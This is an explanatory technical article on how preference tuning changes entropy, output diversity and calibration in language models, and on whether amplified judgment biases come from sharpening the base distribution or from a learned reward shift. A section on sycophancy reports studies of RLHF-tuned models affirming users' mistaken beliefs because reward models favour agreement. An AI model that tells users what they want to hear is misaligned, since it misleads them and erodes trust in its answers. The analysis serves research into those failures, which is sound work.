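# Entropy, diversity and calibration in preference-tuned and base language models, and what they show about amplified judgment biases

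## What is compared and how entropy, diversity and calibration are measured

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A base model has been trained only to make these predictions. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are base models that have been trained further, partly on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. This further training usually makes a model's answers less varied and its probabilities match its accuracy less well.

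Some tuned models also show stronger judgment biases than their base models, such as favouring one answer however the question is worded. One explanation for these observations is that tuning sharpens the base model's distribution, which means raising its probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them. This can turn a 60–40 lean into an 80–20 lean even if the reward favoured neither answer. The competing explanation is that the reward itself favoured the answer. Both predict narrower distributions, so distinguishing them depends heavily on which models researchers compared and what they measured.

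### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, developers adjust a model to give the highest possible probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. Formally, training minimizes the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe the problem with stopping there as a mismatch of objectives, since predicting text well differs from doing what a user wants.

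Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) partly closes the gap by training the model further to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses, a separate reward model learns to score the chosen response higher, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the language model so that its responses score better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same sort of comparisons without a separate reward model. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on checkable answers, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program sets the reward by comparing the final number with the known solution or running tests on the code, so the reward need not involve human preferences.

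*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest published records of such a sequence. The Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for every stage. Two lines of models, Think and Instruct, go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and a third, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

However, models with the same stage label can differ in how they were trained. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) notes that the Instruct line's SFT starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. The order of stages also varies across developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage for the open model Apertus 1.5. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and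 reasoning traces in the last part of the Olmo 3 base model's pretraining, so some of what one might attribute to tuning could already be present in the base model.

Most comparisons have far fewer training stages to work with. A developer may release only a base model and a finished chat model or, as with Qwen 3 32B, no base model. The difference between a base model and its chat model combines the effects of imitation, preference and checkable rewards, which need not change a measure in the same direction and apparently don't for calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one Qwen3-4B model in several ways on identical data and found well-calibrated confidence after SFT and worse calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning. The starting point was itself an instruction-tuned model, so this is not a base-model comparison. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance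 in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that SFT and reinforcement learning on checkable answers both raised accuracy, but only SFT gave good calibration.

SFT can also make a model more overconfident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident errors at each stage of Tülu 3, another open sequence of checkpoints, and the number rose from 63 to 258 during SFT, before any preference data was used. Any post-training stage could therefore be the reason a chat model is more overconfident than its base model, so the gap alone is weak evidence about human preferences.

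### Token entropy and temperature

Token entropy is the uncertainty of the next-token distribution. For probabilities p₁, p₂, … it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a model continues "My favourite season is" with spring at probability 0.5, summer at 0.25, and autumn and winter at 0.125 each. The entropy is 0.5×1 + 0.25×2 + 0.125×3 + 0.125×3 = 1.75 bits. If tuning changes the probabilities to 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy drops to 0.62 bits. The entropy would be 2 bits if all four seasons were equally likely and 0 if one were certain. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely options, which is 3.4 before tuning and 1.5 after. This is the idea behind the branching factor.

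Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which answers they belong to. If tuning had put 0.90 on winter and 0.02 on spring, the entropy would still be 0.62 bits. A fall in entropy could therefore mean that tuning strengthened the model's original leaning or reversed it. This is the main reason entropy measurements alone are weak evidence about the cause of a bias.

Temperature is the knob that changes entropy without any training. The model computes a raw score zᵢ, or logit, for each token, and sampling at temperature T uses

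pᵢ(T) ∝ exp(zᵢ/T) ∝ pᵢ^(1/T).

At T = 0.5, the season probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 become about 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05, with an entropy of 1.19 bits. At T = 2, they flatten to about 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18, with an entropy of 1.94 bits. Sampling below T = 1 is the same as sharpening with a power of 1/T. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising the temperature of a single distribution never lowers its entropy or changes the order of the options.

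Lowering the temperature can raise the entropy of a whole response, because in practice the software applies the temperature to each token separately. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token counterexample. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. After a 1, the second token is close to a coin flip, and after a 0 it is almost certain. Lowering the temperature makes the first token more likely to be 1, after which the second token is still uncertain. With their numbers, the entropy of the pair rises from about 1.52 bits at T = 0.5 to about 1.55 at T = 0.1. The effect is small and the example artificial, but it means that "tuning acts like a lower temperature" is a claim about particular distributions and does not automatically apply to full texts.

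### Output diversity

Output diversity is how much complete responses to the same prompt differ. Researchers measure it by sampling several responses and comparing them, because a model can spread its probability over many tokens and still produce the same content every time.

The usual measure of diversity in wording is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words or tokens) divided by the total number. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" together contain six two-word runs, four of them distinct, so the score is 0.67. This ratio depends on the length of the text, so Karouzos and colleagues instead divide the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected if the same quantity of text were drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary.

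To measure diversity of meaning, researchers use an embedding model to turn each response into a vector, with related texts getting vectors that point in similar directions. Embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between all pairs of response vectors. A distance near 0 means the responses have nearly the same meaning, as measured by the embedding model.

The average distance has a drawback: it flattens out. A large sample split evenly among 2, 4 or 8 unrelated ideas has an average distance of about 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that gives 2, 4 and 8 instead. Put the similarities between n responses in an n × n matrix K, with 1s on the diagonal, and take the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n, which add up to 1. The Vendi score is

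VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

the exponential of an entropy. It runs from 1, when all responses are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common, and it reads as an effective number of different outputs. Four responses that form two identical pairs have eigenvalues 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and a score of 2. Three identical responses and one unrelated one give 0.75 and 0.25, and a score of 1.75. For just two responses with a similarity of 0.8 the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is 1.38.

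Diversity scores based on similarity depend on how well similarity is measured. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated 90 pairs of responses for similarity in meaning and form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches responses sentence by sentence. It had no significant correlation with the ratings of form. Answers to the same prompt almost always share a topic, and embeddings pick up topic. A low embedding distance is therefore decent evidence that responses are about the same thing, but weaker evidence that they make the same points.

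### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence p, a share p turn out to be right. A reliability diagram shows this as a curve. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and plot the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

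ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Take 100 answers in three bins:

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.115. The model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, which can't be seen from the ECE alone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list further weaknesses. ECE changes with the choice of bins, and a model can get close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with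 equal numbers of predictions, while others use bins of equal width, so ECE values from different papers are not strictly comparable.

Confidence itself can come from at least three places.

A model's answer-token probabilities give its confidence directly when the prompt lists the answer options. If the options are lettered, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in answer B. Kadavath and colleagues note that without listed options, the probability of a correct answer is split among its paraphrases, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

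To measure agreement among samples, researchers ask a model the same question many times and calculate the share of responses that give the most common answer. Free-text answers must first be grouped by which ones count as the same, and semantic calibration builds on such groupings. The most common answer can also be wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that a majority vote over 16 samples did worse than a single answer for every model they tested.

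Stated confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work in which it was sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities of instruction-tuned models, and they warn that good calibration on one signal does not imply good calibration on another. For models that reason before answering, calibration also depends on when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began reasoning, but its confidence in finished chains of reasoning was more useful for identifying reliable chains than the confidence of models trained by other methods.

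Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed developers' recent reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found that none reported calibration.

### How the measures come apart

Three hypothetical models answer the same 100 yes–no questions. Model A always puts 0.98 on its answer and is right 98 times, so its entropy is 0.14 bits and its ECE is 0. Model B also always puts 0.98 on its answer but is right only 70 times, so it has the same entropy and an ECE of 0.28. Model C always puts 0.60 on its answer and is right 90 times, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits and an ECE of 0.30. Low entropy is appropriate for A but not for B, because only A's accuracy matches its confidence. C would be better calibrated if it put higher probabilities on its answers.

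Outputs can also vary in wording while repeating the same idea. Suppose a model answers a request for a metaphor about time with "Time is a river", "The hours flow past like a stream" and "Days run on as water does", each a third of the time. The first token has an entropy of 1.58 bits and all 14 two-word runs are distinct. But all three answers express one idea, so the Vendi score would be 1 under a similarity measure that treated them as identical. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Olmo 3 family, where tuning made the wording more varied on some open-ended tasks while the embedding distance fell.

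### What else can change between the two models

Several other things tend to differ between the base and tuned models in an experiment, and each can produce or hide a difference in the results.

- The chat template, meaning the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, narrows output by itself. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, kept the weights and sampling settings of five tuned models fixed and removed only the template. Diversity rose in 41 of 45 comparisons, and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one story task it doubled, from 0.19 to 0.38. With the template, entropy was lower early in the response. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) saw metaphors for time go from mostly rivers and weavers to mirrors, currencies and shadows once the template was gone. Yet the natural design, which *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) follows,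 gives the base model the bare prompt and the tuned models their templates. Any drop then includes the template's share. One can reply that tuned models learned their response to the template in tuning, and for someone who just wants to know how a chat model behaves that is fair. For a test of sharpening it is a problem, since the two distributions no longer answer the same prompt.

- Prompt format affects calibration down to details that look trivial. *Mind the Gap* (2025) changed only whether the space before an answer letter belongs to the same token as the letter. That was enough to change which model came first on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and it cut calibration error by up to a factor of four. Base models often need worked examples in the prompt before they answer in a usable form, and Kadavath and colleagues found that such examples improve calibration. Qiu and colleagues give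 their base models three examples and for that reason treat them as a reference point only, not as a stage to compare directly with the tuned ones.

- Sampling temperature has no neutral setting. Karouzos and colleagues sample every model at T = 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Matching the settings is the right control for a comparison of weights, but it makes the base model less varied than it would be in its normal use.

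- Response length enters nearly every measure. Longer responses have lower total probability and more room to differ. *The Alignment Paradox* deals with this by holding answers to about three tokens at every stage and also measuring the entropy of the first token alone.

- Removal of wrong answers looks like lost diversity. If a base model solves a sum in 8 of 16 attempts and writes eight different wrong numbers in the rest, a tuned model that is right 16 times will score as far less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute diversity twice, over all responses and over the correct ones. On one set of programming problems nearly all of the loss came from removed errors, while on a test of following formatting instructions most of it remained among correct answers. A moral dilemma has no answer key, so nobody can make this correction for the judgments where the biases appear.

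## What sharpening predicts and how it differs from a learned preference

Sharpening and a learned preference can change a model's answer to a single question by exactly the same amount. Their effects differ across several questions, especially where the base model leans against the preference or doesn't lean either way. Distinguishing them requires a strict definition of sharpening, because researchers also use the word for changes that come entirely from a reward.

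### Raising probabilities to a power

In the strict sense, tuning sharpens a model if there is one number γ above 1 such that, for every answer y,

p_tuned(y) = p_base(y)^γ / Σ p_base(y′)^γ.

The sum runs over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from γ, the formula contains only the base model's probabilities, so the result can't depend on whether an answer is true or whether raters liked it. As γ grows, the probability concentrates on the answer that was already most likely under the base model.

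Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening more broadly, as any process that tilts a model toward responses with a higher "self-reward". A self-reward is a score the model produces without outside feedback, such as its confidence in a response or its verdict when it acts as a judge. Their theory uses the simplest one, the log-probability of the whole response. They wanted to explain how a model can improve without new information. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely response is computationally hard, so ordinary sampling may miss some of what the model knows. They drew 50 responses per question and kept the one with the highest self-reward. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step.

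Sharpening helps when likely responses tend to be correct, but on a judgment where the base model has a bias, it would strengthen that bias.

### What RLHF does to the base model's odds

The standard RLHF objective rewards high-scoring responses and penalizes distance from a reference model:

maximize E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, r is the learned reward, and π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning, usually an SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the responses of π. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π is

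π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it costs nothing exactly when π equals π*.

For two answers A and B, Z cancels from the ratio:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

RLHF therefore multiplies the reference odds by a reward term rather than raising them to a power. If two answers have the same reward, their odds don't change, however small β is, so a 60–40 lean in the base model stays 60–40. This is a difficulty for the sharpening account, because the objective itself doesn't produce a γ above 1.

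The reward can produce an exponent above 1. If the reward is the reference model's log-probability, exp(r/β) becomes π_ref^(1/β), and the optimum is π_ref raised to the power γ = 1 + 1/β. A β of 2/3 gives γ = 2.5. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states the same identity for the objective of Huang and colleagues. More generally, if the reward is α times the reference log-probability plus some other score, then γ = 1 + α/β and the other score produces the shift. Human ratings would contain the log-probability term if raters had a typicality bias, a preference for text to which a base model assigns high probability.

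*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 3B-parameter models on either a task reward or the base model's own log-probabilities. Training on the log-probabilities was highly unstable, although sharpening at sampling time could compete with training on the task reward. These results concern accuracy, but they suggest that reinforcement learning does not easily produce the sharpening described by γ, even when the reward targets it directly.

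*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses "sharpening" more loosely, as is now common in work on reasoning, to mean that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on solutions the model could already find easily. The sign of this is a gain in success on one attempt that shrinks when the model gets many attempts. But the paper analyses a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, which gives every correct solution the same factor, exp(1/β), and leaves the odds between any two correct solutions unchanged. In the strict sense of sharpening, γ is 1 and the change comes entirely from the reward. Evidence that reinforcement learning "sharpens" reasoning models is therefore not, on its own, evidence that it raises base probabilities to a power.

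### One equation for both

For a judgment with two possible answers, write a probability p as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds are 0 at 50%, positive above and negative below. Sharpening multiplies them and a reward adds to them:

tuned log-odds = γ × base log-odds + δ.

Pure sharpening has γ above 1 and δ = 0. A pure reward shift has γ = 1 and δ = (r(A) − r(B))/β.

Suppose the base model gives answer A a probability of 60%, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and the tuned model gives it 73%, or 1.01. Sharpening with γ = 2.5 explains this change, since 2.5 × 0.41 ≈ 1.01. A reward shift of δ = 0.61 explains it equally well, so no further measurement on that one item can distinguish the two explanations.

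If the base model gives 30% on an item, sharpening lowers that to 11%, while the shift raises it to 44%. The table adds a few more items. Its last column divides the shifted model's log-odds by 2.5, which is the same as sampling a one-token answer from that model at a temperature of 2.5.

| Base model | Sharpened, γ = 2.5 | Shifted, δ = 0.61 | Shifted, then T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 44% | 48% |
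| 45% | 38% | 60% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 56% |
| 60% | 73% | 73% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 94% | 75% |

A temperature of 2.5 returns every entry in the sharpened column to the base model's value. In the shifted column, it does this only for the 60% item, which it was chosen to fit. The 30% item would need the temperature lowered to 0.28 rather than raised.

Like sharpening, a shift can turn a weak lean into a firm one, but the weak lean is the raters' rather than the base model's. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward difference between two answers equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. The shift δ is therefore the raters' log-odds divided by β. With β = 0.1, a shift of 0.61 needs a reward difference of only 0.061, which corresponds to raters choosing A 51.5% of the time.

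### Tests that separate them

Since sharpening keeps the order of the options, it never moves an option's probability across 50% when there are only two. A constant shift of 0.61 towards A reverses every item on which the base model gives A between 35% and 50%. Mattei and Loureiro prove more generally that changing the temperature is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the top answer. One well-measured reversal is therefore enough to reject pure sharpening, but finding none is much weaker evidence against a shift, because a shift produces no reversals if the base model leans strongly on every item or already leans towards the answer that the reward favours.

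The temperature test is stricter because one temperature, applied to all items, should bring the tuned model's probabilities back to the base model's. The test is demanding only if the items differ. It is weak when applied to a single average bias score, since some temperature can often match one number. The comparison of gender bias in Anthropic's 2022 assistants is a temperature test.

High temperatures also bring in tokens that are not answers. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, most of them instruction-tuned, to draw random numbers from stated distributions. They also fine-tuned each model for the task. No single sampling temperature let the original models match the fine-tuned versions on both how often their answers were valid and how closely those answers fit the stated distribution.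 Even with the best temperature for each prompt, picked after the fact, only the smallest original model, Qwen3-0.6B, did better than both of its fine-tuned versions. They didn't test pretrained models for comparison, and the target was the distribution in the prompt, so the results don't count against sharpening, but they do show why a temperature test on judgments should use only the probabilities of the listed answers.

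The size of the change also helps distinguish sharpening from a shift, but only when measured in log-odds. Sharpening with γ = 2.5 adds 1.5 times the base log-odds, which is 0 at 50%, 0.61 at 60% and 3.30 at 90%. The shift adds 0.61 everywhere. In percentage points, sharpening no longer changes larger leans more. It moves the 60% item by 13 points but the 90% item by less than 10, because the latter cannot go above 100%. A researcher who plotted percentage points could conclude that large leans grew least.

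Researchers often measure a bias as the difference between answers to two wordings of the same question. If the 30% and 60% items are two such wordings, the base model has a framing effect of 30 points. Sharpening widens it to 63 points (11% against 73%), while the shift leaves it at 29 (44% against 73%). A constant δ cancels out of the difference in log-odds, so a general preference for one answer, such as "no", is a poor explanation of an amplified framing effect. The reward explanation needs a δ that changes with the wording.

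With enough items, one can plot tuned log-odds against base log-odds and read off γ as the slope and δ as the intercept. Mattei and Loureiro trace the version without an intercept to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether forecasts were calibrated. If the base log-odds come from only a few samples each, noise will make the estimated slope too low.

The other, deeper problem is that the reward shift δ may vary across items and correlate with the base model's existing preference. Base models learn from human writing and reward models learn from human ratings, so both may pick up the same opinions. If δ were 1.5 times the base log-odds on every item, the data would look exactly like sharpening with γ = 2.5. The slope alone therefore can't identify the cause of the change, and separating the causes also requires measuring the reward on the same answers.

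### Why lower entropy does not settle it

In the example, sharpening and the shift both lower the entropy of the 60% item from 0.97 bits to 0.84. On the 30% item, sharpening lowers the entropy from 0.88 bits to 0.49, while the shift raises it to 0.99. A fall in entropy on most items might therefore point to sharpening.

Lower entropy doesn't distinguish sharpening from a learned preference if the preference shift is large. With δ = 3, the 60% item rises to 97% and the 30% item to 90%. Entropy falls to 0.20 and 0.48 bits, even though there is no sharpening (γ = 1) and the majority answer to the 30% item has reversed. Any reward strong enough to override the base model's leanings will narrow the distribution in this way.

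In the limit, maximizing reward without a KL penalty puts all the probability on the highest-reward response, even if raters preferred it by only 51% to 49%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure toward a single outcome, and that the KL penalty only restrains it. On this account, a tuned model can lose nearly all its diversity without the base model's lean contributing.

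### Single tokens and whole responses

So far we have treated each answer as a single item with one probability. Real answers are often sentences, so it matters whether the power applies to the probability of each token or of the whole response. Temperature acts on each token, whereas the sharpening that Huang and colleagues analyse acts on whole responses.

Suppose a model begins its answer with "No" 40% of the time and then always stops. It begins with "Yes" 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each complete "Yes" response has a probability of 20%. Take γ = 2.

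Suppose a model gives one "No" response with probability 0.4 and three different "Yes" responses with probability 0.2 each. Sampling token by token at a temperature of 0.5 squares the first-word probabilities, giving 0.16 for "No" and 0.36 for "Yes", so after rescaling "Yes" rises from 60% to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses instead gives 0.16 for "No" and 0.04 for each "Yes" response, or 0.12 together, so "Yes" falls to 43%. Sharpening whole responses therefore reverses the model's lean towards "Yes", even though it keeps the four responses in the same order of probability.

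*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof of why this happens. Token-level temperature rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 after every token, by a factor that depends on the text so far, while sharpening of whole responses rescales only once, at the end. In the example, the squared probabilities of the continuations add up to 1 after "No" and to 1/3 after "Yes", so rescaling at that point triples the weight of the "Yes" responses. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), sharpening of whole responses generally favours tokens with few but likely continuations, while low temperature favours tokens with many unlikely ones. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), constructs a two-token case in which low temperature almost never picks the first token that sharpening of whole responses favours.

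Sampling from the sharpened distribution of whole responses is hard because, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) explains, the correct probability of the next token depends on a sum over everything that could follow it. Karan and Du use a Markov chain that repeatedly proposes changes to a full response and accepts or rejects them based on their probability.

For judgment biases, the tests of sign and temperature are unambiguous when the answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B", because the two kinds of sharpening are then the same. With free-text answers, a reversal could come from whole-response sharpening if one answer can be worded in more ways than the other. This exception matters for a typicality bias, which would act through ratings of complete responses.

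### A reward for agreement: the case of sycophancy

The reward explanation requires a δ that depends on the wording of the prompt, and sycophancy is one example. A sycophantic model affirms what the user seems to believe even when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the strongest formal case that the reward alone can amplify such a bias.

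Let g(y) be any property of a response, for example 1 if it agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) be the factor by which RLHF reweights a response. The average of g after tuning is E[g·w]/E[w], with both averages over the base model's responses. Subtracting the base average E[g] gives

change in g = Cov(g, w) / E[w].

The covariance, E[g·w] − E[g]·E[w], is positive if responses with the property tend to have larger weights. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when agreeing responses are over-represented among high-weight responses. This result holds for the ideal optimum of the RLHF objective, which real training only approximates.

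When g is either 0 or 1, the formula becomes

change in probability of agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E[w].

Here p is the base model's probability of agreeing, m₁ is the average weight of agreeing responses, and m₀ is that of correcting responses. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the base model's answer. If m₁ is twice m₀, a base probability of 50% rises to 67%, 20% rises to 33%, and 2% rises to only 4%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a biased reward has little effect on a model that is confident in its own knowledge.

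In log-odds, the same result is tuned log-odds = base log-odds + ln(m₁/m₀). The log-odds of all three models shifted by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This is the equation above with γ = 1 and δ = ln(m₁/m₀), and it holds even when each answer covers thousands of responses.

The variance term also gives another way to tell the accounts apart. A small shift of δ in log-odds changes the probability by about δ·p(1 − p), which is largest where the base model is undecided. Slight sharpening changes it by about (γ − 1)·p(1 − p) times the base log-odds, which is zero for an undecided model and largest for one that leans about 82% to one side. Both effects vanish near 0% and 100%, so stability in confident models favours neither account. The accounts differ most clearly on undecided items. Suppose the base model answers yes 50% of the time whichever side the user takes, and the reward for agreement is worth 0.61 in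 log-odds. The tuned model then says yes 65% of the time to a user who hopes for yes and 35% of the time to one who hopes for no. Sharpening a one-token answer could not have produced this 30-point bias, which the base model didn't have.

Under weak optimization, only the average rewards matter, so sycophancy rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimization, rare responses with very high rewards can matter more than the averages. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while correcting responses have a reward of 0 except for one in a hundred with a reward of 3. Agreement increases at β = 1 but decreases at β = 0.4. When there are only two possible answers, raising γ in sharpening can't reverse the direction of the change like this.

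The tilt in the reward would have to come from the ratings. Each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response has some log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the average of these log-odds over pairs equals the gap in average reward. This average can be negative even if raters usually choose agreement, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharma and others which found that, with truthfulness and other qualities held constant, raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception.

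Their experiments measured the reward directly, using factual questions with an added cue such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a follow-up asking "Are you sure?". For each prompt they generated 128 responses, 64 under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, and scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

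So the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Style may also explain part of the gap on the other prompts, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. An instruction to support the user makes responses warmer and less hedged, and they did not control for length or sentiment.

They then tested whether this tilt predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, drawing N responses from an SFT version of Llama 3 and keeping the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on those where it had favoured correction. This was partly inevitable, because a scorer that favours agreement will select agreement. The result is still informative because they had measured the tilt on scripted responses from different models, and it carried over to the SFT model's natural responses.

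Best-of-N selection can't test sharpening against a reward shift, though. The reward alone decides which sample survives, so γ plays no role unless the reward itself tracks the base model's probabilities. The experiment shows that a tilted reward is enough to amplify a bias. Evidence on whether this happens in actual RLHF is limited to one comparison, in which an SFT model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. Shapira and colleagues did not fit a slope and an intercept to the change, and they started from an SFT model rather than a pretrained one.

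The two accounts also imply different fixes. Raising the temperature undoes sharpening. For a reward shift, Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest change that stops sycophancy from growing is to subtract β·ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing responses whenever that number is positive. This correction removes exactly δ, but they leave testing it experimentally to later work.

### When the reference model overrides the preference

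The reward-shift equation also implies that the tuned model keeps the reference model's lean at full strength, since γ is 1. This can look like sharpening. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat the retained lean as a defect of RLHF, because the tuned model fails to reproduce the raters' preferences even if the reward model captures them perfectly.

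Xiao and colleagues write the tuned model's probability for each of two responses as the product of the reference model's preference and the reward model's preference, rescaled so the two probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the tuned model matches the raters only if the reference model is indifferent. Suppose the reference model prefers response A at 99% and raters prefer B by 70% to 30%. The product is 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.297 for A and 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007 for B, so the tuned model still prefers A at 98%. If the reference model puts A at 100%, no finite reward can change that. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme preference collapse, because the tuned model ignores B even if most raters prefer it.

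To see how common such lopsided reference probabilities are, they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences on the same pairs were spread much more evenly. They suspect response length is the cause, since longer responses have lower total probability regardless of content. This makes the finding less relevant to judgment biases, because a model can assign a higher probability to the shorter response without favoring the opinion it expresses.

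The outcome also depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1, the raters' 70–30 preference counts ten times as much in log-odds, and the tuned model in the example would choose B 98% of the time. In either case, tuning carries over the reference model's lean without magnifying it. So preference collapse can explain why a tuned model has an extreme bias that its raters lacked, but not why the bias is larger than it was before tuning.

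Xiao and colleagues' remedy amounts to setting γ to 0. They replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the ideal tuned model depends only on the reward. In its pure form this ruined the text, because the reference probabilities also encode which strings are readable language. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B, a measure of how improbable its text is per token, rose from about 7 with standard RLHF to 2,344. A compromise drops the reference model only among responses to which that model assigns a reasonably high probability. This reduced the mismatch between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

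## Anthropic's 2022 assistants: gender bias and calibration matched by temperature

Anthropic researchers ran an early version of the temperature test in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's RLHF models linked occupations to gender more strongly than the models they were trained from. Lowering the temperature of those starting models to about 0.6 gave nearly the same bias scores. Later that year, Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature of similar RLHF models to 2.5 largely repaired their calibration. Sharpening would produce both results, but neither is precise enough to rule out a learned preference.

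### The starting models

Bai and colleagues trained RLHF models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They skipped SFT and started from context-distilled models.

Context distillation trains a model to behave as though a fixed prompt always came before its input. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the method with a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The original model p₀ reads a text X with the prompt C in front of it, the new model p_θ reads X alone, and training minimizes

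KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

over texts from a large corpus. Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt does something else. If C is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, a model that has C in its prompt expects 64 next, and context distillation aims to copy that expectation. A model fine-tuned on the list has learned that texts like it are common, so it doesn't expect a new text to begin with 64.

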